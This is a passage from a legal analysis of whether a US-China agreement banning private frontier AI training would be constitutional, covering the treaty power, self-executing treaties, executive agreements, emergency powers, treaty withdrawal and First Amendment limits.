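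But Hillhouse's reason does not fit frontier training, because China has an obvious interest in whether an American company builds a system that could escape control or break into Chinese computers. Treaties have also long restricted what a country builds on its own land. Thomas himself quotes Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century authority on international law, who listed promises "not to fortify certain places" among the ordinary subjects of treaties. France made such a promise in 1713, when it agreed to demolish the fortifications of Dunkirk, which Britain feared. A promise to stop frontier training would serve much the same purpose. The main difference is that fortresses belonged to governments, while data centers mostly belong to companies. Thomas does not say whether that difference matters, and he admits that the line between international and domestic affairs may not always be obvious.

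Critics of Thomas's test think it would rule out far too many treaties. Human Rights First's *The Supreme Court Issues Its Decision in Bond* repeats a warning by David Golove and Martin Lederman that it would prevent treaties on the environment, health, terrorism and kidnapping. This is probably an exaggeration, because Thomas would allow treaties about real dealings between nations, and terrorists and polluted rivers cross borders. A treaty banning frontier training might survive for the same reason, but that is uncertain.

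### Justice Alito's test

Alito wrote separately that treaties must address matters of "legitimate international concern". He applied this test to the chemical weapons treaty's particular requirements, rather than only to the treaty as a whole. He considered the heart of the treaty valid because controlling true chemical weapons was a matter of great international concern. But if the treaty also required the United States to criminalize acts like Bond's, which the states usually police, he thought that requirement exceeded the treaty power.

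A judge using this test would look at diplomatic evidence and what U.S. states have traditionally regulated. A company's training run above the cap would be at the heart of an AI treaty. The university's run probably would be too, because a thief could do as much damage with its weights as with OpenAI's, and states have not traditionally regulated research computing. The case for the treaty's validity would be weaker if it required the United States to punish the professor's conversation, or the graduate student who spends an afternoon adjusting a downloaded model. Alito would still uphold the statute in those cases if another enumerated power, such as the commerce power, supported it.

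### Shared understanding between governments

Hollis agrees with Thomas and Alito that treaties need an international subject, but he rejects their assumption that a fixed line separates international matters from domestic ones. In his theory, a subject is international when the people who make and apply treaties share a belief that it is.

That belief has to exist at several stages. Governments must think the subject worth negotiating, or there will be no treaty. The president and two thirds of the senators must then accept the treaty, and the Senate can attach conditions that narrow it. If the treaty needs an implementing statute, Congress must agree as well. Finally, a court may have to decide whether a particular prosecution falls within the shared concern. Hollis reads *Bond* as a failure at this last stage. No justice objected to the chemical weapons treaty as a whole, but all refused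 to treat Bond's prosecution as an international matter.

What counts as a proper subject for a treaty can change over time. Governments once considered their treatment of their own citizens a domestic matter and later signed treaties about it. The United States, by contrast, once made treaties with Native American nations but later treated its relations with them as a domestic matter.

This describes how treaties get made but does little to limit them. By the time a company sued over the sample statute, the president, the Senate, Congress and China would all have agreed that private training was an international matter. The court would have little left to decide except whether the treaty's purpose covered that company, which is close to Alito's question.

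### Weapons, drugs and human rights

The chemical weapons treaty is closest in purpose to the proposed AI treaty, because both require governments to stop private people from making something dangerous. It also shows that a treaty can have an international subject even when it applies to a private laboratory.

Narcotics treaties cover conduct more like AI development. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961), which the United States joined in 1967, requires governments to limit the manufacture and possession of listed drugs to medical and scientific uses. It covers even drugs made and used within one country, since smugglers can draw on any uncontrolled supply. When Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act, it described the convention and similar agreements as a way to control "international and domestic traffic". The convention is good evidence of what presidents and senators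 have considered a proper subject for a treaty, but weaker evidence of what courts would accept, because the Supreme Court upheld the act in *Raich* under the commerce power and did not have to consider the treaty.

Human-rights treaties are harder to defend under Thomas's test. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States joined in 1992, mostly concerns how a government treats people in its own territory. Michael Ramsey would allow treaties on any matter of genuine concern to the parties. Law & Liberty's *Federalism and the Treaty Power* replies that one nation's strong concern about another's citizens does not make the matter intercourse between nations. It compares this to free speech law, where people may care strongly about someone's words without being harmed by them.

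That distinction between caring about another country's conduct and being harmed by it makes the AI treaty easier to defend. An American model that broke into China's power grid would harm China directly. An agreement that required American chatbots to be politically neutral toward American users would be harder to defend because it would look much more like a human-rights treaty.

### What the two governments said in 2026

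A court would probably also ask whether governments had treated AI as an international problem before anyone needed that argument in court. The United States and China agreed to set up shared guardrails for advanced models during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). Semafor reported that Bessent described a narrower aim, "best practices" to keep the models away from nonstate actors.

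On September 23, seventeen senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with President Xi Jinping on the development, testing and use of frontier models. In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for the talks to cover development standards, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying that both sides complied. They did not ask for a ban, and there were far fewer of them than the 67 senators whose votes an Article II treaty could need.

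While Xi was in Washington that week, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Officials had also discussed giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

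China has said more about loss of control. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 that they should prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua Russian service's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

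The most specific result in Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

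The record is good evidence that both governments consider AI risk an international matter, but much weaker evidence that they consider private training one. The military understanding covers only the two governments' own forces, so a company could train a model of any size without violating it. A challenger would also quote Trump's objections to global regulation. Those objections would matter much less if he or a later president signed a treaty, since governments can change their minds about what needs an international agreement.

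### Rivalry and pretext

Supporters of a treaty argue mainly from rivalry between countries and from harm across borders, and the argument from harm is better. The argument from rivalry is that a country that stops training alone gives up its lead and may not make anyone safer, so stopping is worth much more if China stops too. But many domestic laws would also work better if other countries adopted them. A country with a high minimum wage may lose factories to one without, and if that were enough to justify a treaty, the president and the Senate could set wages by treaty. Harm across borders distinguishes frontier training from most such cases, so opponents who doubt that future models will be dangerous have a better legal argument than those who accept the danger.

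Opponents could also argue that the treaty is really industrial policy. Clause 2 partly supports this argument, because it would bar private companies from frontier training and reserve it for a developer that the treaty's parties own. A government that wanted a share in a profitable monopoly might write the same clause. But trade treaties also divide up markets, so an economic motive does not make a treaty's subject domestic.

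A claim of pretext would be stronger if the United States had chosen a partner with no frontier AI development to restrict. Suppose the president signed an AI treaty with Monaco, which has no frontier developers, and the Senate approved it so that Congress could regulate the university. A judge could reasonably conclude that Monaco had agreed to nothing of value. That conclusion would be much harder to reach about a treaty under which China stopped its own training runs and admitted inspectors.

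After *Holland*, the pretext argument is hard to win even when a treaty's purpose is open to doubt. Senator Root suggested the bird treaty while the 1913 law was in constitutional trouble, and the Court still upheld the new law that implemented the treaty. *Bond's Breaches* observes that the bird treaty was at least arguably designed to get around limits on domestic power, while the chemical weapons treaty was not. The AI treaty would be an odd way to evade those limits, since the government needs it for so little of the ban. An Article II treaty also would not help a president who lacked the votes for an ordinary statute, because it needs more votes in the Senate and Congress would still have to pass the sample statute.

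### Whether a court would decide

Government lawyers might argue that only the president and the Senate can judge whether a subject is international. Courts do leave some "political questions" to the elected branches, but in *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Supreme Court said that not every case touching foreign relations is one of them. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), it held that courts could decide whether a law about passports for Americans born in Jerusalem was constitutional, even though the subject was diplomatically sensitive. If someone faced 20 years in prison under clause 1, a court would very probably rule on whether Congress had the power to enact it.

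A court could decide whether frontier AI training is a proper subject for a treaty without examining that subject closely. In *United States v. Lue* (1998), a federal appeals court considered an attempted kidnapping in New York that prosecutors had charged under the law carrying out a treaty on hostage taking. The defendant argued that the treaty dealt with a domestic matter. The court thought hostage taking, which terrorists often used, was plainly a grave concern to other nations, so it did not define the limits of the treaty power.

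An older ruling, by a federal appeals court in 1957, was less deferential. The United States and Canada had made a treaty in 1950 about the water of the Niagara River, and the Senate added a condition that Congress must approve any American project to use the American share. The court held that the condition was not part of the treaty because it concerned only how Americans would divide authority among themselves. The Supreme Court vacated the decision because the dispute had become moot, so it is not binding, but it suggests that judges may enforce a subject limit when a provision makes no difference to the other country. Clause 1 would matter a great deal to China, but a provision reserving the international developer's jobs for Ohio might not.

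*Stepping back from the precipice in Bond* (Golove and Lederman 2014) points out that no theory for limiting the treaty power won more than three votes in *Bond*. Lower courts therefore have no settled test for which subjects a treaty may cover, and in a case against OpenAI they could avoid choosing one by relying on the commerce power.

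## Whether an agreement binds companies without an act of Congress

If the Senate consented to the AI treaty but Congress never passed the sample statute, OpenAI could almost certainly keep training above the cap. The United States would have a treaty obligation to China to ban such training, but American prosecutors could not charge anyone for doing it. A president who ordered companies to stop would probably lose in court, unless Congress had already passed a law that clearly allowed the order.

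### One treaty with two readings

Under the Supremacy Clause, American courts can apply some treaties directly, as if Congress had passed them. These treaties are called *self-executing*. Other treaties only commit the government to act later, and courts can't enforce that commitment until Congress passes a law to carry it out. In Britain, by contrast, a treaty of either kind almost never changes domestic law until Parliament acts.

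The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829). An 1819 treaty with Spain dealt with land grants Spain had made in territory it was giving up. According to the English text, the grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice Marshall read this as a promise that Congress would confirm them, so a man claiming land under such a grant could not rely on the treaty in court. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the justices saw the Spanish text for the first time. It suggested that the treaty itself confirmed the grants, and the Court held that the treaty was self-executing.

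Courts have applied many treaties directly since then, especially treaties about foreigners' property. In *Kolovrat v. Oregon* (1961), for example, the Supreme Court relied on an 1881 treaty with Serbia to let Yugoslav relatives inherit property that Oregon law denied them.

### José Medellín and the World Court

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for taking part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The police had not told him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to. Medellín first complained about this after his trial and first appeal, and the Texas courts held that he had waited too long.

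Mexico then sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (the World Court), which hears disputes between countries. In the *Avena* judgment of March 2004, the World Court held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. It ordered the United States to have their convictions and sentences reconsidered "by means of its own choosing", even for those who had missed a state deadline. President George W. Bush disagreed with the World Court's reading of the convention but decided to comply. In February 2005 he declared in a memorandum that the United States would meet its obligation by having state courts give effect to the judgment. A week later his administration gave notice that the United States was leaving the agreement that had let Mexico sue.

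Texas refused to reopen the case, and the Supreme Court ruled for Texas 6–3. No one disputed that the United States had an international duty to obey *Avena*. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, held that this duty was not law that a Texas court had to apply. The duty came from the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the World Court's decisions. Roberts read those words as a promise of future action by governments, not an instruction to judges. He noted that the charter's remedy is also diplomatic, since the country that won can only turn to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. That veto would be pointless if World Court judgments automatically bound American judges. Nobody had identified a country whose courts treated these judgments as binding at home.

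Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that the majority was looking for explicit wording that treaties seldom contain. Countries differ in how they bring treaties into domestic law, so negotiators have little reason to settle the matter in the text. Sloss (2012) similarly argues that in the vast majority of cases, neither the treaty nor the record of its making specifies which American officials must carry it out, so judges invent an intention and attribute it to the treaty's makers. These are fair criticisms of how courts read old treaties, but the drafters of a new one can avoid the problem by stating their intention in the text.

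The ruling also addressed Bush's memorandum. The administration argued that by joining the treaties the United States had implicitly authorized the president to carry them out, and that presidents have their own power to settle disputes with foreign countries. Roberts rejected both arguments. He reasoned that only Congress can turn a treaty promise into domestic law, and that when the Senate consents to a treaty without domestic effect, it implicitly refuses to let the president give it that effect on his own. The president could still use diplomacy or persuasion. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which put the United States in breach of its obligation.

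Courts would very probably read the treaty behind the sample statute the same way they read the UN Charter. Its parties promise to prevent private frontier training, and a promise to prevent something usually requires further action by the government that made it. Under that reading, the promise would not bind OpenAI until Congress acted.

### What a self-executing AI treaty could do

The drafters could instead write that no person may train a model above the cap, and that this rule takes effect as domestic law on ratification. The Senate would have to accept that wording, but it often insists that a treaty is not self-executing. If the Senate did accept it, the treaty would override conflicting state laws.

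The attorney general might also be able to ask a court to stop a forbidden training run. In *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let the federal government sue to limit how much water Chicago took from Lake Michigan. Justice Holmes wrote that no statute had to authorize the suit, which rested partly on the country's treaty obligations to Britain. If OpenAI ignored such an order, a judge could punish it for contempt.

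But the government could not prosecute OpenAI for breaking the treaty, because the accepted view is that a treaty cannot create a federal crime. In *The Over the Top* (1925), federal officers seized a British schooner that sold whiskey off the American coast during Prohibition. The government relied on a new treaty that let officers board British ships farther from shore. The judge dismissed the case because Congress had not made the sale a crime at that distance, and a treaty could not make it one.

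The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether a treaty can create crimes without an act of Congress, and Article VI makes no exception for criminal law. Still, the rule that it can't fits two settled principles. Federal courts have held since 1812 that they can't punish anyone for a crime Congress has not defined. The House must also approve federal criminal laws, and a treaty that created crimes would let the president and the Senate bypass it. The inspectors in clause 5 would need an act of Congress too, because the government can't pay them unless Congress appropriates the money.

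### Four ways to make the agreement

Since the ban needs a statute anyway, the president might prefer an executive agreement, which doesn't require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents often choose this route. A 2026 draft of the Restatement, published on The ALI Adviser, the website of a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, reports 702 Article II treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Most of the executive agreements had some basis in a statute. Only about 5.5 percent of U.S. international agreements reached between 1946 and 1972 rested on the president's authority alone.

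| Form | Votes needed | Effect on companies at home | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Can be law if self-executing, but can't create a crime | In practice the president, though Congress may resist |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses | The statute that approves it can contain the whole ban | Presidents often claim the power to leave, but only Congress can repeal the statute |
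| Sole executive agreement | None | Very little, outside a few uses such as settling claims | Any later president |
| Nonbinding pledge | None | None | Either government, at any time |

A congressional-executive agreement looks like the most practical choice. Congress could approve the agreement and enact the sample statute in one bill, whereas an Article II treaty would need the votes of as many as 67 senators and then a separate statute. Even if a filibuster meant the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, that would be easier to get than 67. Either form would bind China to the same extent, because international law treats both as treaties.

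President Richard Nixon also used this form for arms control when he sent the 1972 SALT I agreement, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles for five years, to both houses for approval. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) treats the constitutionality of such agreements as firmly established. That is the view of the president's own lawyers. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe has argued that the Constitution's treaty procedure is exclusive, and a State Department lawyer noted in 1988 that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. A court would probably still accept the form for an AI agreement, because Congress can regulate nearly all frontier training under the commerce power. An Article II treaty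 would be safer for the few applications of the agreement that might depend on *Holland*.

The weaker forms would be useful only for promises the government can keep by itself. A president could agree with China that federal laboratories will not exceed the cap, and then order the laboratories to comply. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions is such a promise, and appears to be nonbinding. A similar pledge about private training would depend on the companies' willingness to comply.

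### The rule on agreements that limit armaments

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 might forbid a president to make the AI agreement alone. It bars any action under any act that would oblige the country to limit "the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States in a militarily significant manner" without an Article II treaty or further legislation by Congress (22 U.S.C. § 2573(b)).

The rule probably doesn't cover a limit on private training. The U.S. Code defines arms control broadly enough to include "armaments of all kinds", but it doesn't define armaments, and "armaments of the United States" most naturally means weapons that belong to the government. OpenAI owns its models, and people mostly use them for ordinary work.

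The argument for applying the rule is stronger than it first looks because the armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies. If those companies can't train stronger models, the military can't buy them. A senator could compare this to an agreement that closed every private shipyard, which would limit the navy without mentioning it. The comparison would be more persuasive if the military used frontier models to attack foreign computers or choose targets. If the agreement also stopped the Pentagon from training its own models, the rule would very likely apply.

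Even then, the rule would not require a two-thirds vote, because an ordinary statute approving the agreement would be enough. It would mainly block a sole executive agreement. Because the rule restricts actions taken under a statute, a president might try to avoid it by claiming to act under the Constitution alone.

### A president acting alone

Suppose a president signs an agreement with China, asks neither house of Congress for a vote, and orders American companies to stop training above the cap. The usual test for such an order comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because he feared a strike would cut off the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it.

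Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result, sorted presidential actions into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has been silent, the president must rely on the office's own powers, and it is often uncertain whether they are enough. When Congress has forbidden the action, expressly or by implication, the president can win only by showing that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had chosen other ways to deal with strikes.

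A presidential order to AI companies would probably count as a case where Congress has been silent, unless an existing statute authorized it. Congress has neither passed a ban nor forbidden one, and the failure of a single bill, such as the Sanders-Casar bill, would be weak evidence of what Congress as a whole wants. The president would then need a constitutional power over private computing, and *Youngstown* suggests that there isn't one. Truman could not take control of steel mills even during a war, so a president would struggle to justify closing data centers in peacetime. The president's position could be even weaker if the Senate had consented to a treaty that was not self-executing. In *Medellín*, the justices put Bush's memorandum in the category of forbidden actions because the treaty it sought to enforce was not self-executing.

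Defenders of the order would cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which shows that a sole executive agreement can take something valuable from an American company. The engineering firm Dames & Moore had sued Iran's government for about $3.4 million in unpaid bills. To free the hostages in Tehran, the United States agreed to end such lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. No statute expressly let the president suspend the claims, but the Supreme Court upheld the deal because presidents had settled claims against foreign governments for almost two centuries and Congress had accepted the practice.

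Presidents have no comparable history of ordering companies to stop developing a product because a foreign government asked. Dames & Moore lost only its lawsuit against a foreign government and could still seek its money from the tribunal, whereas OpenAI would lose part of its domestic business and get nothing in exchange. The justices have since discouraged attempts to extend the Dames & Moore decision, most recently in 2026, when they called it "exceedingly narrow".

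### Emergency powers after the tariff case

A president would do better to rely on a statute, and the most likely candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, and then block or prohibit many kinds of transactions. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, that Congress uses clear words when it delegates its power to tax, and that no earlier president had read the act to allow tariffs.

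This reasoning weakens the legal basis for an AI order less than one might expect, because a ban on training is not a tax and the act includes the verb "prohibit". Roberts also declined to define the outer limits of the president's powers under the act.

The harder problem is that the act covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A president could probably use it to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, but would have a weaker case against an American company that trains on its own chips in Texas. Government lawyers might argue that OpenAI's foreign shareholders have an interest in its chips and weights. But that theory would let the president shut down almost any large American company, since nearly all of them have some foreign shareholders. It also would not reach the Ohio university, which has no shareholders.

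The threat must also come mainly from outside the country. A president could name Chinese AI as the threat and describe the American ban as necessary to get China to stop. Trump defended some of his tariffs similarly, as pressure on other governments to act against drug smuggling. The Court of International Trade rejected that argument in 2025 because it thought the law required a more direct response to the threat. The Supreme Court did not decide the point.

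A court might also reject the order under the *major questions doctrine*, which requires the executive branch to show that Congress clearly granted any extraordinary power it claims under a vaguely worded law. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the power to "waive or modify" the rules of student loan programs did not let the secretary of education cancel $430 billion in debt. Closing a whole field of research to private companies would surely count as extraordinary.

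Only Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Barrett relied on this doctrine in *Learning Resources*. They refused to make an exception for emergencies or for tariffs' effect on foreign relations. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation of the statute. The three dissenters would have given the president more room in foreign affairs. Gorsuch noted that Kagan and Sotomayor had read several other emergency laws generously, so a president who faced a real AI disaster might hope for their votes. A challenge to the order would therefore be less predictable than a challenge to another tariff, though the government would probably lose because of the limit to foreign property. The doctrine does not threaten the cap in clause 1, because Congress itself would have set the number.

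### Leaving the treaty

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how the practice of ending treaties changed. In 1798 Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France were no longer binding. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate usually authorized or approved a withdrawal, and the president notified the other country. In 1899 President William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own, and withdrawal by the president alone became normal during the twentieth century.

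The Supreme Court has never decided whether presidents can end treaties without Congress's consent. Several members of Congress sued President Jimmy Carter for ending a defense treaty with Taiwan on his own. In 1979 the Court ordered the dismissal of the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, without a majority opinion. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early to rule because Congress as a body had not opposed Carter, but he said the Court would have to rule if Congress did oppose him.

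In 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The Justice Department had concluded in 2020 that only the president may decide to leave a treaty and that Congress can't restrict that decision. It was defending Trump's withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. Trump had ignored a law that required 120 days' notice to Congress.

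Congress could put a similar restriction in the sample statute, but someone would have to sue to enforce it. A plaintiff needs a personal injury, and a fear of dangerous AI shared by millions of people probably would not count. AI companies might welcome the end of the treaty and have no wish to sue. The best plaintiff would probably be the House or the Senate, suing as a body to protect its vote. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might accept such a suit.

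Whoever ends the treaty, the statute stays in force until Congress repeals it. (Rosenkranz's argument that Congress might lose the power to keep it would affect only the parts that rest on the treaty alone.)

A president who left the treaty could therefore leave China free to train frontier models while American companies still faced prison for it under clause 1. The president might tell prosecutors to ignore the statute, as Trump did in 2025 with the law against TikTok. Few companies would spend billions of dollars on that assurance, since prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges and could do so under the next president. Congress could prevent this by providing that the ban lapses when the treaty ends, but a president who can leave the treaty without Congress could then lift the ban the same way.

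## Whether a treaty can override the Bill of Rights

No AI agreement, whatever its form, can free the government from the Bill of Rights. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that an international agreement could do so in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). A treaty might still help the government win a rights case by giving it a better reason for a restriction. Whether it would is a much less settled legal question, and one that matters more to a ban on frontier training.

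### Two murder trials and an executive agreement

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England, and Dorothy Smith killed hers, an Army officer, in Japan. Both women were civilians, but a federal law let courts-martial try anyone who accompanied the armed forces abroad. Military courts tried them without a jury, convicted both of murder despite evidence that they were insane, and sentenced them to life in prison. A military appeals court reversed Covert's conviction because of errors over her insanity defense. While she awaited a second court-martial, her lawyers asked a civilian court to free her. Smith's father brought a similar case for his daughter.

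The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the government relied partly on a 1942 executive agreement with Britain. Britain let American military courts handle all crimes committed there by American servicemen and their dependents, and the United States promised that those courts would be willing and able to try such cases. A similar arrangement applied in Japan. The government argued that the courts-martial were a necessary and proper way to keep these promises, which is close to the reasoning that had succeeded in *Holland*.

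In June 1956 the Court upheld both trials on a different ground, that the right to a jury did not protect Americans tried abroad. It then agreed to hear the cases again. Two justices from the majority retired, and a third, John Marshall Harlan, changed his mind. A year after its first ruling, the Court decided 6–2 that the military could not try either woman.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, answered that no agreement with a foreign nation can give any branch of government a power free from the Constitution's restraints. Otherwise the president and the Senate could in effect amend the Constitution without following the amendment procedure. Black also pointed out that a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. Because Congress must obey the Constitution, it would be odd to exempt treaties, which Congress can override.

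In *Holland*, Holmes had relied on the difference between Article VI's wording for acts of Congress and its wording for treaties. Black thought the framers chose the wording for treaties so that those made before the Constitution, especially the peace treaty with Britain, would stay in force. Black's explanation is more convincing. It also weakens one of Holmes's arguments, though Black did not say so.

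The other two justices in the majority, Felix Frankfurter and Harlan, decided only that courts-martial could not try civilian dependents for capital crimes in peacetime. Harlan thought some constitutional guarantees might not apply abroad where they would be impractical. Neither adopted Black's statement about agreements, so in 1957 it had only four votes.

Later cases removed most of the doubt. In 1960 the Court extended the ruling to dependents accused of lesser crimes and to civilian employees of the armed forces. In 1988 a five-justice majority quoted Black's statement about agreements and called it well established.

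### What *Holland* still allows

Black saw no conflict with *Holland*, because Missouri had relied on the Tenth Amendment, which does not limit powers that the Constitution grants, such as the treaty power. The Bill of Rights' other guarantees forbid certain actions even when the government is using a power it has. If the AI treaty gave the federal government the power to regulate the Ohio university, the university could no longer argue that the government lacked that power, but it could still argue that the regulation violated its right to free speech.

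The rule predates *Reid*. Black quoted *Geofroy v. Riggs*, and Chan Robles' *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power* cites an 1871 case, *The Cherokee Tobacco*, in which the Court said that a treaty obviously cannot change the Constitution. The Court made both remarks in cases where it did not strike down a treaty. *Reid* did not strike down the agreement with Britain either, and only stopped the government from using courts-martial to carry it out. An American court could likewise strike down clause 4 of the sample statute while the United States remained bound by the promise to China that the clause carries out.

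### Who can claim these rights

Black wrote that the Bill of Rights protects citizens when their own government acts against them abroad. So if OpenAI moved a training run to Norway and Congress extended the ban to American companies there, OpenAI could probably still challenge the ban under the First Amendment.

A foreign company operating abroad could not invoke the First Amendment against a treaty, so DeepSeek would have no such claim if American diplomats persuaded China to stop its training runs. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), foreign affiliates of American aid groups had to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive U.S. money. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that the requirement did not violate the affiliates' First Amendment rights, because foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution.

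Foreigners who live in the United States, by contrast, have free speech rights, and a subsidiary that DeepSeek incorporated in California would be an American company with its own rights. Americans who wanted to use the Chinese parent company's models could also rely on the right to receive information, as the reader of communist propaganda did in *Lamont*.

### Signs outside embassies

In 1937 Secretary of State Cordell Hull asked Congress to restrict protests at foreign embassies in Washington. The United States had 338 diplomatic posts of its own, and many Americans in China were sheltering in diplomatic compounds. The next year Congress banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring its government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". The same law made it a crime to gather there and refuse a police order to leave.

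In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Boos v. Barry* (1988), Michael Boos and Bridget Brooker wanted to hold signs such as "RELEASE SAKHAROV" outside the Soviet embassy, in support of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. The government defended the law restricting such signs partly by citing the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which requires the United States to take "all appropriate steps" to protect the peace and dignity of embassies.

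The protesters had lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Finzer v. Barry* (1986). Judge Robert Bork accepted that a treaty does not supersede the First Amendment. But he thought this treaty reflected interests that the Constitution itself gives weight to, including war, peace and the country's standing abroad, so courts should hesitate to dispute the elected branches' judgment that a restriction was necessary. In *Jewish Defense League, Inc. v. Washington*, a 1972 case about embassy protests, the court had similarly described the country's duty to protect embassies as an interest "of a higher quantum" than keeping pickets from disturbing a school.

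Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented, arguing that a treaty, like a statute, expresses a political judgment about the national interest that a court must still test. Government officials had sworn that poor security for embassies in Washington would endanger American embassies abroad, but none had said that rude signs would. If foreign governments responded in kind, Wald noted, they might simply let their own citizens wave rude signs at American diplomats.

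The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (1987) argued that protecting foreign embassies made it easier to ask other governments to protect American ones. It asked the Supreme Court to defer to Congress's predictions about how those governments would react.

The justices struck down the ban on signs by five votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called the interest in protecting diplomats "powerful indeed", partly because other countries would protect Americans in return. But she quoted *Reid* and concluded that an interest does not automatically become compelling under the First Amendment because international law recognizes it. The Court left open whether international law could ever change the analysis.

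The Court did not need to decide whether the interest was compelling, because the ban failed either way. In the rest of the country, a different federal law carried out the same treaty by punishing people who threatened or harassed foreign officials, while still allowing picketing. The government could not explain why Washington needed a stricter law. The Court upheld the rule on gatherings, which the D.C. Circuit had limited to those that threatened an embassy's security or peace.

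*Boos* would cause the most trouble for clause 4. If Britain joined the AI treaty and implemented it without a list of forbidden training methods, a professor could ask why the United States needed one. The government would need a specific answer, such as evidence that American researchers discover most of the methods that make the cap easy to evade. A promise to take "appropriate steps" would help the government less than a promise to restrict particular methods, because a milder law could satisfy the vague wording.

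### Deference on foreign affairs

The government won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support," including training or expert advice, to foreign groups that the secretary of state has designated as terrorist organizations. Some Americans wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which had carried out attacks in Turkey, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully.

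The Court accepted that the law restricted their speech and upheld it 6–3. The government had predicted that even peaceful help would free a group's resources for violence, make the group look more legitimate, and damage relations with allies such as Turkey. Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations* explains that the Court deferred to this judgment even without extensive concrete evidence. The three dissenters wanted better proof that teaching people to petition the United Nations would lead to terrorism.

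This deference would help lawyers defending clause 1, who would have to rely on predictions about future models and about what China would do. But the law in *Holder* covered only speech coordinated with designated foreign groups and left people free to praise those groups independently. Chief Justice Roberts also declined to suggest that Congress could ban the same support for domestic organizations. OpenAI would be training its own model in the United States, so a court could demand more evidence from the government without contradicting *Holder*.

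*Boos* and *Holder* can be reconciled by comparing what Congress had done in each case. In *Boos*, Congress had already found a milder law sufficient almost everywhere, which undercut the government's claim of necessity. In *Holder*, by contrast, Congress had removed an earlier exception for some humanitarian aid and left only narrow ones, such as those for medicine and religious materials. Congress should therefore avoid passing the sample statute alongside exceptions that contradict the statute's rationale. Clause 2 risks creating such a contradiction because it lets one developer do what the statute treats as too dangerous for anyone else.

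### The argument from reciprocity

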